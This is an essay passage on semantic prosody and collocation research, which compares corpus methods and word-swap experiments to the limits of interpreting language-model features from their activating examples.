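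Louw and Chateau (2010), in *Semantic prosody for the 21st Century*, describe a prosody as a "consistent aura of meaning" that comes from a word's collocates. Critics have objected that linguists use the term in several incompatible ways, and that a pattern across many texts doesn't by itself explain how someone reacts to one of them. The method is also a problem because, as Dilts and Newman (2006) describe it in *A note on quantifying “good” and “bad” prosodies*, researchers usually judge for themselves whether the contexts are positive or negative, often with the help of concordance lines. Similarly, when an explainer model finds a theme in ten passages, the result depends on how the model interprets them.

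Experiments can answer part of the objection. Hauser and Schwarz (2023), in *Semantic prosody*, report studies in which people read the same statement with one word changed. One statement was about a made-up medical outcome, "endocrination of abdominal lipid tissue". People inferred that the outcome was bad when the verb was "caused", but not when it was "produced". They also thought worse of a person who had "utterly" changed than of one who had "totally" changed. Readers couldn't have known anything about endocrination, so the verb must have influenced their judgment.

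Swapping "caused" and "produced" is an intervention, so it supports the claim that word choice changes what readers think, which a corpus count can't do. It doesn't settle whether the negative attitude is part of the meaning of "cause" or an inference readers have learned to make from the words that usually appear near it. The two words may also differ in other ways that affect how readers respond.

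Evert points out that words collocate for different "reasons". His headings for the collocates of "bucket" include idioms, compounds, technical terms and "facts of life". "Kick" is a collocate because of an idiom about dying, and "water" presumably because people carry it in buckets. A high score doesn't distinguish between these two cases, though only "water" is evidence about what a bucket is.

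This is why the word "means" doesn't appear in the three claims about features. Researchers can establish that a feature responds to business competition, that it raises the probability of "war" and that the model relies on it in both respects, without deciding whether the feature represents the concept of a trade war. That further claim requires an account of what representing a concept involves, which a longer list of collocates or activating examples won't provide.
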